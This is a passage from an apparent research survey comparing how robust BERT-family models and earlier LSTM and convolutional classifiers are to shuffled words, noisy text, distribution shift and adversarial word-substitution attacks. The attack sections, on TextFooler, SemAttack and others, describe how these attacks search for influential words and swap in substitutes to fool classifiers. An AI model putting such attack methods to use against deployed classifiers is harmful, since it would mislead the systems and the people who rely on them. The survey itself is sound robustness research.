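| DistilBERT | 80.0 | 77.5 | 96.8 |
| InferSent | 65.8 | 84.2 | 90.4 |
| Convolutional | 63.1 | 77.3 | 92.6 |
| BiLSTM | 66.2 | 80.0 | 92.5 |

A model that ignored word order completely would have 100% in the middle column. InferSent and the BiLSTM come closest, and the two large transformers are furthest away, though they still repeat their answers far too often. The ranking is less clear on a Chinese dataset, where RoBERTa-large kept 72.6% of its correct answers, between the BiLSTM's 70.1% and the convolutional network's 80.8%.

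The last column, from which Sinha and colleagues take their headline figure of 98.7%, is a poor measure because a model that guessed at random among three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 attempts.

By these figures, RoBERTa-large's average accuracy over all the shuffled pairs is about 67%, a drop of 23 points, and the BiLSTM's is about 62%, a drop of 4. The BiLSTM dropped less because it had made less use of word order in the first place, so the size of the drop alone is a misleading measure of robustness. Moradi and Samwald's reordering test has a milder version of this flaw, because it counts every changed answer as a loss even where the new order changes the meaning.

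Sinha and colleagues gave two experts on inference 200 shuffled sentence pairs that RoBERTa-large had answered correctly. The experts got only 58% and 38% right. The transformers were also more confident about shuffled pairs than the earlier models. There is some evidence that the transformers use traces of grammar, since they were more likely to keep the right answer when words still had their usual kinds of neighbours, such as a noun beside an adjective. The earlier models did not show this pattern.

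Training can correct much of this insensitivity to word order. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to spread its probability evenly over the three labels for shuffled pairs. The share of pairs with at least one shuffled version labelled correctly fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, about what a model would get by giving every shuffled pair the same label. Accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't suffer. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) trained models to mark shuffled text as invalid. This made both BERT models and attention models with word vectors more sensitive to order, so pretraining isn't strictly necessary for learning it.

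### Noisy text and generative models

By 2026, the more practical comparison was between encoders and generative language models. Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Bangla in *Beyond Clean Text*. The task is to find the word in a news sentence that reports an event, such as an attack or an election, and assign it to one of 40 types. The encoders are BanglaBERT, pretrained on Bangla, and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. The generative models are small open models from the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, which Sijan and colleagues also fine-tuned on the task.

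The test sets were clean news, automatic transcripts of television news, and copies of the clean news with simulated typing errors in 10% to 40% of the words. The scores are macro-F1, which penalizes both missed and false detections and gives all event types equal weight. The prompts for the generative models included definitions of the event types.

| Model and training text | Clean news | Transcripts | Typing errors |
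|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT large, clean | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 |
| XLM-R large, clean | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, clean | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 |
| BanglaBERT large, clean and transcripts | 68.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| XLM-R large, clean and transcripts | 71.2 | 69.3 | 62.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, clean and transcripts | 65.6 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clean and transcripts | 65.0 | 66.4 | 61.6 |

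After training on clean news, BanglaBERT large lost an average of 14.6 points across the two kinds of noise, and XLM-R large lost 11.4. Gemma lost 4.0 and Llama lost 2.7. Sijan and colleagues conclude that the generative models, Gemma and Llama, are more robust. But XLM-R large still had the highest average score of the four on noisy text, at 59.2, compared with 56.6 for Gemma and 54.9 for Llama.

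Adding transcripts to the training data cut BanglaBERT large's average loss to 7.9 points, but nearly all of the improvement was on transcripts. Its score on typing errors rose by only two points, while Llama's rose by seven. Some of the gain on transcripts may come from having more training examples, since the transcripts nearly doubled the training set and contain different sentences from the clean news.

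The encoders were weakest when the typing error was in the event word, where the larger generative models did significantly better. When the errors affected only the surrounding words, most differences disappeared, and XLM-R often beat the smaller generative models. Size helped the generative models. Llama's average loss was 6.4 points with one billion parameters and 2.7 with eight billion, while the large encoders lost slightly more than the standard ones.

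Larger generative models also appear to cope well with typos in English. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reviews tests of several language models on misspelt text and reports that GPT-4 was the most resilient and came close to human readers. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so current models probably do better.

*CDAE* (Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that makes BERT's vector for an English sentence change less when words are missing or replaced by synonyms. The paper measures how similar the vectors stay, but not whether a classifier gives better answers. During training, a program altered 70% of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each sentence, sometimes by deleting them. Few sentences keep their meaning after that, so some of the stability the network learns may be a failure to register changes in meaning, like a BiLSTM's insensitivity to word order.

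## Attacks that choose the changes for each model

An adversarial attack is a program that searches for a change that makes a particular model give a wrong answer. Pruthi and colleagues' program did this with typos. Most attacks on text classifiers replace words with near-synonyms, so the right answer should stay the same.

On a fixed altered test, every model faces the same altered sentences. An attack has a whole set $S(x_i)$ of permitted versions of each sentence $x_i$ to choose from. Worst-case accuracy is the all-versions score over that whole set. If $f$ is the model, $y_i$ the right answer and $N$ the number of sentences, it is

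$$A_{\text{worst}}=\frac1N\sum_i \min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf 1[f(x')=y_i].$$

As with typos, a model can get nearly all the versions right and still score close to zero, because there are so many. Replacing any three words in a twenty-word review, with ten possible substitutes for each, gives more than a million versions.

These attacks search for changes to a sentence that make a particular model fail, but no program tries every possible change. A search can miss changes that would cause a failure, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the model's true worst-case accuracy. A model can score well because it is robust or because the search works badly against it. Two models are also usually tested on different sentences, because the attack chooses the changes for each model.

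### TextFooler

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, the best-known attack of this kind. TextFooler deletes each word in turn to measure how much it affects the model's answer. It then replaces words, starting with the most important, with others that have similar vectors and the same part of speech, as long as a separate network rates the new sentence as close enough in meaning to the original. It stops when the model's answer changes. The attack needs only the model's probability for each label.

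Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test items from each of several datasets. These include MR (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews) and AG News (news items on four topics). The recurrent model is an LSTM with GloVe vectors on five of the datasets and ESIM on the two inference datasets.

| Dataset | Recurrent model, before | Recurrent model, after | BERT, before | BERT, after | Words changed, recurrent model | Words changed, BERT |
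|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 80.7 | 3.1 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| IMDB | 89.8 | 0.3 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Yelp | 96.0 | 2.1 | 97.0 | 6.6 | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| AG News | 91.3 | 3.8 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 18.6% | 22.0% |
| Fake news | 94.0 | 16.4 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 10.1% | 11.7% |
| SNLI | 86.5 | 5.1 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.1% | 18.5% |
| MNLI | 77.6 | 7.7 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 14.5% | 15.2% |

Under attack, BERT was more accurate than the LSTM on all five classification sets, and TextFooler had to change more words to fool it. But BERT's lead was small compared with the accuracy both models lost. On MR, BERT lost 74.5 points and the LSTM lost 77.6, and TextFooler changed only about a third of a word more per sentence for BERT. On SNLI, BERT scored 1.1 points below ESIM after the attack, though a gap that small on 1,000 items could be due to chance.

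The texts that TextFooler made against BERT were also less similar to the originals. On AG News, their average similarity score was 0.57, compared with 0.63 for the texts made against the LSTM. Some of BERT's errors may therefore be due to larger changes in meaning.

Training on altered examples recovered much of the lost accuracy on HANS and the aspect-sentiment tests, but it helped little here. It raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI. Unlike a fixed test, these attacks can search for new weaknesses after each round of training.

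### Random words and exchanged reviews

Jin and colleagues also attacked BERT by changing the same share of words but choosing them at random. BERT then scored 68.3% on MR instead of 11.5%, 80.8% on AG News instead of 12.5%, and 59.2% on SNLI instead of 4.0%. Most of the damage depends on finding the right words to change. Ordinary synonyms would probably do even less harm than the random attack, because the program still picked a damaging substitute for each word.

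They didn't run this random control on the LSTM, and the scores under attack alone can't show which model copes better with synonyms in general. Yang et al. (2023), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, estimate how common the harmful substitutions are, and use this to explain why a few chosen words easily fool BERT although it copes well with real-world noise.

A second control tests each model on the altered texts that fooled the other. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM, and the LSTM correctly classified 85.1% of those that had fooled BERT. On ordinary IMDB reviews, BERT scored 90.9% and the LSTM 89.8%, so each model classified the other's failures almost as accurately as ordinary reviews.

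A test set altered to fool one model is an unfair test of another. Reviews chosen because they fool BERT would make the LSTM look robust, and vice versa. A fair comparison has to test each model on the examples made against the other. In that comparison, BERT leads the LSTM by about three points on IMDB and leads ESIM by 59.3% to 54.6% on SNLI. These leads are only about two points larger than those on unaltered text.

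In Jin and colleagues' IMDB results, the convolutional network correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews changed to fool BERT but only 74.9% of those changed to fool the LSTM. These results don't support their conclusion that texts changed to fool BERT, the more accurate model, fool other models more often.

### Changing a single word

In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) allowed each attack to change only one word. They compared an LSTM with an attention layer, a fine-tuned BERT, and a three-layer BERT without pretraining. They attacked all three models on the same 100 Yelp reviews, which every model had classified correctly beforehand. The table shows each attack's success rate in percent.

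| Attack | LSTM | BERT | Small BERT, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Synonym from a list | 27 | 6 | 15 |
| Word with the most attention, random replacement | 62 | 17 | 35 |
| Most influential word, any replacement | 79 | 52 | 53 |
| Most influential word, closest replacement | 78 | 50 | 53 |

BERT is the hardest model to fool in every row. Pretraining seems to help against synonyms, though the small BERT also has fewer layers. Pretraining makes almost no difference when the program can use any word as a replacement.

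The attention results are less fair to the LSTM. Its attention weights feed directly into the vector it uses to classify the review, so they point to the words that matter. For BERT, the program averaged the weights in the first of twelve layers, which are probably a worse guide to the words that matter. BERT may have done well here partly because the search for these words was poor.

On MNLI, synonyms fooled the LSTM on 63% of pairs and BERT on 56%. When the program replaced the most influential word, the rates were 95% and 75%. Hsieh and colleagues also tested translation. Their attack forced a chosen word into the output 27.5% of the time for an LSTM and 10.5% for a transformer. They trained the LSTM themselves but used a transformer that was already trained, so differences in training may explain part of that gap.

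They also asked people to label some of the altered Yelp reviews. People chose the original sentiment for 68.8% of the reviews altered to fool BERT and 52.1% of those altered to fool the LSTM. The second figure is about what guessing between two labels would give. One replacement turned "I truly enjoyed my visit here" into "I truly enjoyed cello visit here", which is odd but still positive. Other replacements must have changed the meaning more, so the 78% success rate against the LSTM overstates how often it was wrong.

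Hsieh and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why self-attention should be more robust. Leaving out the scaling, the attention score of word $j$ for word $i$ is $s_{ij}=x_i^\top W^Q(W^K)^\top x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the words' vectors and $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are the weights that produce queries and keys. If an attack adds $\Delta$ to one word's vector, only one score changes for each of the other words, and it changes by

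$$x_i^\top z,\qquad\text{where } z=W^Q(W^K)^\top\Delta .$$

Suppose that the vectors $x_i$ have length 1 and point in random directions in $d$ dimensions. The squares of a vector's entries then add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. By symmetry, the average of $(x_i^\top z)^2$ is $\lVert z\rVert^2/d$, and so

$$\mathbb E\,\lvert x_i^\top z\rvert\;\le\;\frac{\lVert z\rVert}{\sqrt d}\;\le\;\frac{\lVert W^Q\rVert\,\lVert W^K\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert}{\sqrt d}.$$

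BERT's vectors have 768 entries, so $\sqrt d$ is about 28, and most scores should barely change. But in a recurrent network, changing a word alters every later state.

This is a weak explanation for the results. The bound covers the attention scores, but the changed word also passes a different value vector to the other words. The bound also covers only one layer, and the paper's plots show the change spreading through the sentence in later layers. Real word vectors don't point in random directions, and an attacker looks for the most harmful change, not an average one. There is no bound for the recurrent network, only the observation that later states change, perhaps by very little. Hsieh and colleagues' measurements are better evidence: after a one-word attack, the vectors inside the LSTM changed by 83% of their original length on average, and those inside BERT by 56%.

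### A search that finds BERT easier to fool

In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) got the opposite result with a different search. They attacked BERT and an LSTM with self-attention, which were almost equally accurate (70.6% and 70.5%) on Yelp reviews with five rating levels. Their program uses each model's gradients, which indicate how a small change in a word's vector would affect the answer. It takes substitutes from typos, WordNet synonyms and words with similar BERT vectors. The table shows how often it changed each model's answer, in percent.

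| Substitutes | Yelp, LSTM | Yelp, BERT | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 67.2 | 42.4 | 53.8 | 21.2 |
| WordNet synonyms | 47.9 | 84.6 | 40.7 | 53.8 |
| Similar BERT vectors | 67.3 | 91.3 | 76.5 | 90.2 |
| All three | 88.1 | 97.6 | 86.2 | 92.6 |

BERT was harder to fool with typos, the reverse of what Pruthi and colleagues found, but easier to fool with the other kinds of substitute. With all three kinds, the program changed 4.3% of the words in Yelp reviews to fool BERT and 19.2% to fool the LSTM.

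WordNet synonyms also fooled BERT more often, so the result doesn't depend only on substitutes based on BERT's own vectors, which might favour an attack on BERT. BERT may have been fooled more often because its gradients guide the search better. Wang, Xu and colleagues instead attribute the LSTM's greater robustness to self-attention. However, the LSTM that Hsieh and colleagues tested also had an attention layer, of a different design, and was easier to fool than BERT. Whether BERT holds up better under attack therefore depends on both the search method and the recurrent model it is compared with.

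### Whether the synonyms keep the meaning

An attack succeeds only if the right answer stays the same after the change, and several researchers doubt that it does. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people to rate whether TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28. In one film review, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

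They then raised TextFooler's similarity limits until people agreed on average that the meaning was the same, and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15% on five datasets. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop. Without it, the attack succeeded 53–87% of the time. Success rates from papers with different limits are therefore a poor guide to which model is more robust.

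*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examines four attacks on BERT, including PWWS, which takes substitutes from WordNet, and BERT-Attack and BAE, which use a pretrained BERT to suggest words that fit the context. For each attack, people saw 100 substitutions with a few of the surrounding words and rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the meaning stayed the same, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

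| Attack | Average rating | Substitutions rated above 5 | Success against BERT on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | 85.0% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | 65.0% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | 79.4% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | 14.3% |

Most attacks change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an attack valid only if every substitution in it is valid, and estimate the valid share as

$$P(\text{valid})\approx\sum_i p(i)\,v^i,$$

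where $p(i)$ is the share of attacks that change $i$ words and $v$ is the share of valid substitutions. With TextFooler's $v=0.24$, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, one that changes two words has 6%, and one that changes three has 1.4%. By this estimate, between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks are invalid.

The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this overstates the share of valid attacks, since people are less likely to accept several changes at once. But good substitutions may cluster in texts whose words have close synonyms, and then more attacks would be valid than the formula estimates. The ratings are firmer evidence than the estimate of 96% to 99%.

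They also found that TextFooler compares each new version of a text with the previous version, so the meaning can drift a little at every step. When they made it compare with the original text instead, its success rate fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. Stricter limits on similarity lowered it to 7.5% and 11.1%, respectively.

In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022), Chiang and Lee checked whether substitutes match the sense in which the original word was used. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" fits, but WordNet also lists "urge" for another sense of "recommend". Of 26,600 words that PWWS replaced in AG News items, only 20.2% had a substitute with the matching sense. A program decided which sense each word had, and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable substitute, so the true share may differ somewhat.

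Defenders of these attacks instead mostly ask people which label the altered text should have. This is closer to the classifier's task, because a change in meaning often doesn't change the label. For example, an attack from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) changes "Congress" to "Senate" in a news item. The two words mean different things, but the topic of the story is probably still the same.

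The attacks look better by this standard. Jin and colleagues found that people gave the original and altered versions the same label for 92% of MR sentences and 85% of SNLI pairs. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), annotators chose the same sentiment before and after a synonym swap for 85% of original sentences and 71% of the sentences that its search constructed as weak spots. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that people correctly labeled 93.9% of altered Yelp reviews and 95.6% of unaltered ones. But the participants chose between only two labels, the true one and the wrong one that the attack was aiming for, while BERT chose among five.

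If people still give 92% of TextFooler's altered MR sentences the original label, changed labels can't explain most of its success there. The objection that labels have changed is stronger for inference, where a small change in meaning often changes the answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a running kid, but "a girl is running" does not. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that SNLI pairs TextFooler had made against BERT also fooled the much larger DeBERTa-XXLarge 86.4% of the time. The two models may share a weakness, but the answer the test counts as right may also no longer be correct for some of those pairs.

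Even when the label is still correct, the altered text is often unusual. Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler replaced in AG News items appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while their replacements appeared a median of 18 times. The attack therefore tests how a model handles rare and slightly wrong words more than true synonyms. When they trained BERT on texts with random substitutions of this kind, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp.

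Morris et al. and Hauser et al. applied their stricter limits only to attacks on BERT. Their results show that TextFooler makes BERT look more fragile than it is, but an LSTM might gain just as much from the same limits, so it is unclear whether BERT's lead would grow or shrink.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent work still finds the recurrent model easiest to fool with small changes. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) attacks a BiLSTM, BERT and RoBERTa on several misinformation tasks. Most successful attacks changed one word. With one to three changed words, the BiLSTM was the most vulnerable, followed by BERT and then RoBERTa. The order was reversed among successful attacks with four or more changes. But a model that withstands the first few changes will have more of its failures in that group, so the reversal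 doesn't mean that RoBERTa is weaker against longer attacks.

*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) also covers both families, but does not compare the models directly. It uses three attacks on the BiLSTM and convolutional network but only TextFooler on BERT, and the defences used for comparison also differ.

The 2026 paper with the "Congress" example tests attacks on a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. In one test, three attacks lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to between 73.2% and 82.9%, a much smaller loss than TextFooler caused in 2019. The altered texts also stayed closer to the originals, with average similarity scores between 0.88 and 0.93. TextFooler's scores against BERT ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 on the classification sets, although the two papers may measure similarity differently.

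## Unedited text from a different source

Edited sentences carry traces of how they were edited. For example, the program behind ARTS always adds new aspects at the end of a review, and TextFooler often introduces rare words. A model might do badly on sentences with these traces but still handle what people actually write, or the reverse. One way to check is to train a model on text from one source and test it on unedited text from another. Researchers call this kind of change a distribution shift.

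The drawback is that researchers don't control what changes. Moving from critics' one-line verdicts to amateurs' long reviews alters length, vocabulary and probably difficulty at once, so it is harder to tell what caused a drop in performance.

### Seven datasets and thirteen models

Hendrycks and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of this kind between pretrained encoders and earlier models. Their thirteen models range from a bag of words, through LSTMs and convolutional networks with word2vec or GloVe vectors, to BERT and four of its relatives. They used seven datasets, splitting some by topic or source and pairing others with a similar dataset.

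The table shows four of the shifts. In the first two, a model rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the score is the correlation between its ratings and people's, multiplied by 100. In the other two, the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the score is accuracy. SST-2 has single sentences by critics, and IMDB has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers.

| Trained on → tested on | LSTM, word2vec | LSTM, GloVe | Convolutional, GloVe | BERT | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
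|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → same | 75.7 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 91.8 | 92.8 | 94.2 |
| Image captions → video captions | 38.3 | 43.1 | 57.8 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 94.3 |
| Headlines → same | 66.2 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 87.0 | 88.3 | 91.3 |
| Headlines → news sentences | –1.9 | 25.4 | 10.9 | 69.9 | 63.6 | 75.5 |
| IMDB → same | 89.9 | 91.3 | 91.0 | 91.8 | 92.9 | 94.3 |
| IMDB → SST-2 | 63.7 | 79.9 | 80.0 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 91.0 |
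| SST-2 → same | 87.5 | 87.4 | 84.8 | 91.9 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| SST-2 → IMDB | 78.0 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 92.8 |

The similarity results are the most striking. The word2vec LSTM lost half its correlation when the captions described videos instead of images, while RoBERTa lost none. When the text changed from headlines to sentences from news stories, the same LSTM's ratings no longer correlated with people's, although BERT-large also lost 25 points.

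But the comparison isn't like for like. The earlier models turned each sentence into a vector $u$ or $v$ without seeing the other sentence, and the predicted similarity was just the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

BERT reads the two sentences together, so its attention layers can match their words directly. Matching words this way probably also helped ESIM lose far less than the BiLSTMs on the length test for inference. Hendrycks and colleagues didn't run a model like ESIM on the similarity task, so an unknown part of BERT's lead there comes from reading the pair together.

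Film reviews are a better test because each example is a single text. After training on IMDB, BERT and the two GloVe models scored within a point of one another on IMDB reviews. On SST-2, BERT scored about 8 points higher than both GloVe models. Starting accuracy can't explain that lead, because BERT's was hardly higher than theirs.

The LSTM's 26-point loss with word2vec vectors is probably not typical of recurrent models. The LSTM lost 11.4 points with GloVe vectors, and a convolutional network with word2vec vectors lost only 8.0. The size of BERT's lead therefore depends heavily on which earlier model it is compared with, as it did on the stress tests.

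### Separating the shift from a harder test

In the other direction, from SST-2 to IMDB, BERT-large and the GloVe LSTM both lost 5.3 points, which suggests that pretraining did not make the model more robust. But one test set may be harder than the other, and more so for some models than for others.

Let $m_{ST}$ be a model's score when it trains on source $S$ and takes the test from source $T$. The usual drop then has two parts:

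$$m_{SS}-m_{ST}=(m_{SS}-m_{TT})+(m_{TT}-m_{ST}).$$

The first bracket is the difference between the model's ordinary scores on the two sources. The second compares two copies of the model on the same test, one trained on that source and one trained elsewhere, so it better measures how much the shift itself lowers the score.

For the GloVe LSTM, the 5.3 points break down into –3.9 and 9.2. It finds IMDB easier than SST-2, and this hid most of what it lost by training on the wrong source. For BERT-large, the parts are 0.7 and 4.6. So the tie disappears, and the LSTM paid twice as much for the shift. (The second bracket also reflects how much training text each source offers, so it isn't a pure measure either.)

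The same calculation removes an apparent advantage for BERT in reading comprehension. BERT and DocQA, an earlier model that uses GloVe vectors, answered questions about news stories from CNN or the Daily Mail. When trained on CNN, DocQA scored 9.3 points lower on the Daily Mail than on CNN, and BERT scored 6.6 points lower. When trained on the Daily Mail, both scored higher on CNN, which suggests that the Daily Mail questions are harder. On the same test set, training on the other source lowered DocQA's score by 1.1 points on the Daily Mail and 2.1 on CNN, and BERT's by 1.5 and 1.4. BERT answered far more questions correctly than DocQA but was no more robust to the change of source.

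Sometimes only the simplest models do much worse on text from a different source. Hendrycks and colleagues divided Yelp reviews into American, Chinese, Italian and Japanese restaurants, trained models on one cuisine and tested them on the others. Averaged over the twelve combinations, BERT lost 0.8 points, RoBERTa-large 0.9 and the word2vec LSTM 0.8. A network that just averages the GloVe vectors of a review's words lost 3.9.

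The published results for the remaining two datasets cover only pretrained encoders, so they don't show how BERT compares with LSTMs. BERT trained on MNLI's telephone conversations stayed within a point of its original accuracy on letters and face-to-face conversations. On Amazon reviews, it transferred well between men's and women's clothing but poorly from baby clothes to music.

### Size, distillation and varied pretraining text

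Larger models did not hold up better. When the text changed from headlines to news sentences, BERT-large lost 24.7 points and standard BERT lost 17.1. Between the two film datasets, BERT-large lost the same amount as standard BERT or slightly more. BERT-large usually still scored higher after the change because it had started higher.

Hendrycks and colleagues also report that distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, can reduce robustness. The evidence for this is thin. DistilBERT, a distilled copy of BERT, lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, compared with BERT's 6.6. When the test set was held fixed, however, training on the other news source lowered DistilBERT's score by 1.9 and 1.1 points, about the same as for BERT. On Yelp, DistilBERT gained half a point on average when the cuisine changed.

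The idea that varied pretraining text helps has more support. RoBERTa-large was pretrained on more text than BERT-large, from more kinds of source, and its performance fell less on both film-review shifts and all four similarity shifts. However, RoBERTa's pretraining also differed in other ways, and the amount and variety of text increased together.

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that higher accuracy or the amount of pretraining text can fully explain why pretrained models are more robust. They suggest that learning to predict missing parts of the input may be part of the reason, since similar methods have made image classifiers more robust, but they ran no experiment to test this.

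### Text that fits no label

A film-review classifier has no correct label for a post about motorcycles, so at best it can be less confident than usual, which lets someone set the post aside. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this by giving SST-2 classifiers five kinds of text that weren't film reviews, including newsgroup posts, image captions and sentences from news translation. They flagged a text when the model's highest label probability was low, set the threshold to catch 95% of the non-reviews, and counted how many film reviews they also flagged. Random flagging that caught 95% of the non-reviews would also flag 95% of the reviews.

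The word2vec LSTM's rate averaged 92.2%, barely better than chance, and the GloVe LSTM's averaged 85.4%. BERT's averaged 33.0% and BERT-large's 30.5%. On newsgroup posts, the bag of words' rate was 100%, because it was often more confident about hardware and motorcycles than about films. BERT is clearly better here, but a system that sets aside a third of ordinary reviews isn't much use in practice. RoBERTa-large did worse than BERT, at 43.0%, so extra pretraining text didn't help with this.

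### New passages for an old question set

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the procedure that had produced SQuAD, with the same interface and nearly the same instructions for crowd workers, but took the passages from new Wikipedia articles, the New York Times, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Many comparisons between datasets also change who wrote the questions, what instructions they had and how someone checked the answers. Miller, Krauth and colleagues then ran more than 100 existing models on the new questions, exactly as their makers had submitted them.

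Scores barely changed on the new Wikipedia passages, so the procedure itself added little difficulty. Average F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one, fell by 3.8 points on the New York Times, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. BiDAF is an earlier model that combines LSTMs with attention between question and passage.

| | SQuAD | Amazon passages | Drop |
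|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 69.2 | 16.7 |
| BERT-large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
| People | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |

BERT-large lost a little over half as much as BiDAF. The human participants, who were the researchers themselves after 500 practice questions, lost only 3 points, so the Amazon questions can't be much harder in general. Miller and colleagues checked whether answer types, question grammar or the reasoning required explained the models' losses, and each explained at most a small part. They still don't know which features of Reddit and Amazon text cause the losses.

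Across all the models, scores on Amazon passages rise almost linearly with scores on SQuAD. The slope is 1.36, so the drop from SQuAD to Amazon is 0.36 points smaller for each extra point on SQuAD. BERT-large scores 15.5 points higher than BiDAF on SQuAD, which predicts a drop 5.6 points smaller. The actual drop was 9.1 points smaller, so by this estimate more than half of BERT's advantage in robustness is what its SQuAD score alone would predict.

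This seems to contradict the view that accuracy is a poor explanation, but a line through all the SQuAD models can't separate the effect of accuracy from that of pretraining, because the best models are mostly pretrained and the weakest mostly aren't. The IMDB results come closer to separating the two, because BERT and the earlier models started with similar accuracy there. Individual models can also fall far from the line. XLNet lost nearly 10 points on the New York Times text, while BERT-large lost about 2 and a variant of XLNet didn't have the large drop.

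Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, turned this idea into a measure. If $\beta(a)$ is the score on new sources that the trend predicts for a model with original score $a$, then the model's effective robustness is

$$\rho = a'-\beta(a),$$

where $a'$ is its actual score on the new sources. They tested over 350 pretrained transformers on SQuAD and 15 other question sets. Fine-tuned in the usual way, models with an encoder, a decoder or both had nearly the same effective robustness, and size made little difference. That agrees with what Hendrycks and colleagues found about size, but there were no recurrent models in the comparison.

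The exceptions were models that had not been fine-tuned and answered from a prompt with a few examples or none. The best fine-tuned model scored over ten points higher on SQuAD than the best model with examples in its prompt, but the two were about equal on the other question sets. GPT models also became less robust, by this measure, as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 16 to 1,024. Fine-tuning seems to teach a model patterns specific to one dataset along with the task.

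The trend isn't always linear. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that as models trained on MNLI got better at it, their accuracy on ANLI, a harder inference set, first fell and then rose. They suspect that mid-performing models learn shortcuts such as word overlap, and that stronger ones overcome them.

### Later models and harder shifts

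The film-review test no longer separates good models from bad ones. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 transformers on common pairs of datasets and listed the one with the smallest drop for each pair. An 11-billion-parameter T5 fell from 95.99% to 95.30% when moved from SST-2 to IMDB. DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT with 184 million parameters, fell from 91.41% to 91.09% when moved from IMDB to SST-2. These are the best cases out of 19, but they show that a large drop is avoidable. Gupta and colleagues name 14 dataset pairs that are now too easy to be useful for measuring robustness, although nearly all the paraphrase and fact-checking pairs they tried still caused large drops.

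Yuan and colleagues argue that SST-2 and IMDB were too similar. They measured how close seven sentiment datasets are in meaning, and the critics' film reviews in SST and the viewers' reviews in IMDB were among the closest, at 85 on a scale where identical datasets score 100. They also trained T5-large to label Amazon reviews as positive, negative or neutral. It scored 90.9% on Amazon, 75.2% on SST sentences, 49.9% on tweets and 47.4% on DynaSent, a set that includes sentences people wrote to fool a classifier.

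Without any fine-tuning, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 74.5% on DynaSent and 68.3% on the tweets, well above T5-large. But Yuan and colleagues picked the test sets partly because T5-large did badly on them, which puts T5-large at a disadvantage against any other model. Attacks that choose examples to fool BERT put BERT at a similar disadvantage. Yuan and colleagues also warn that gpt-3.5-turbo may have seen some of the test sentences in pretraining.

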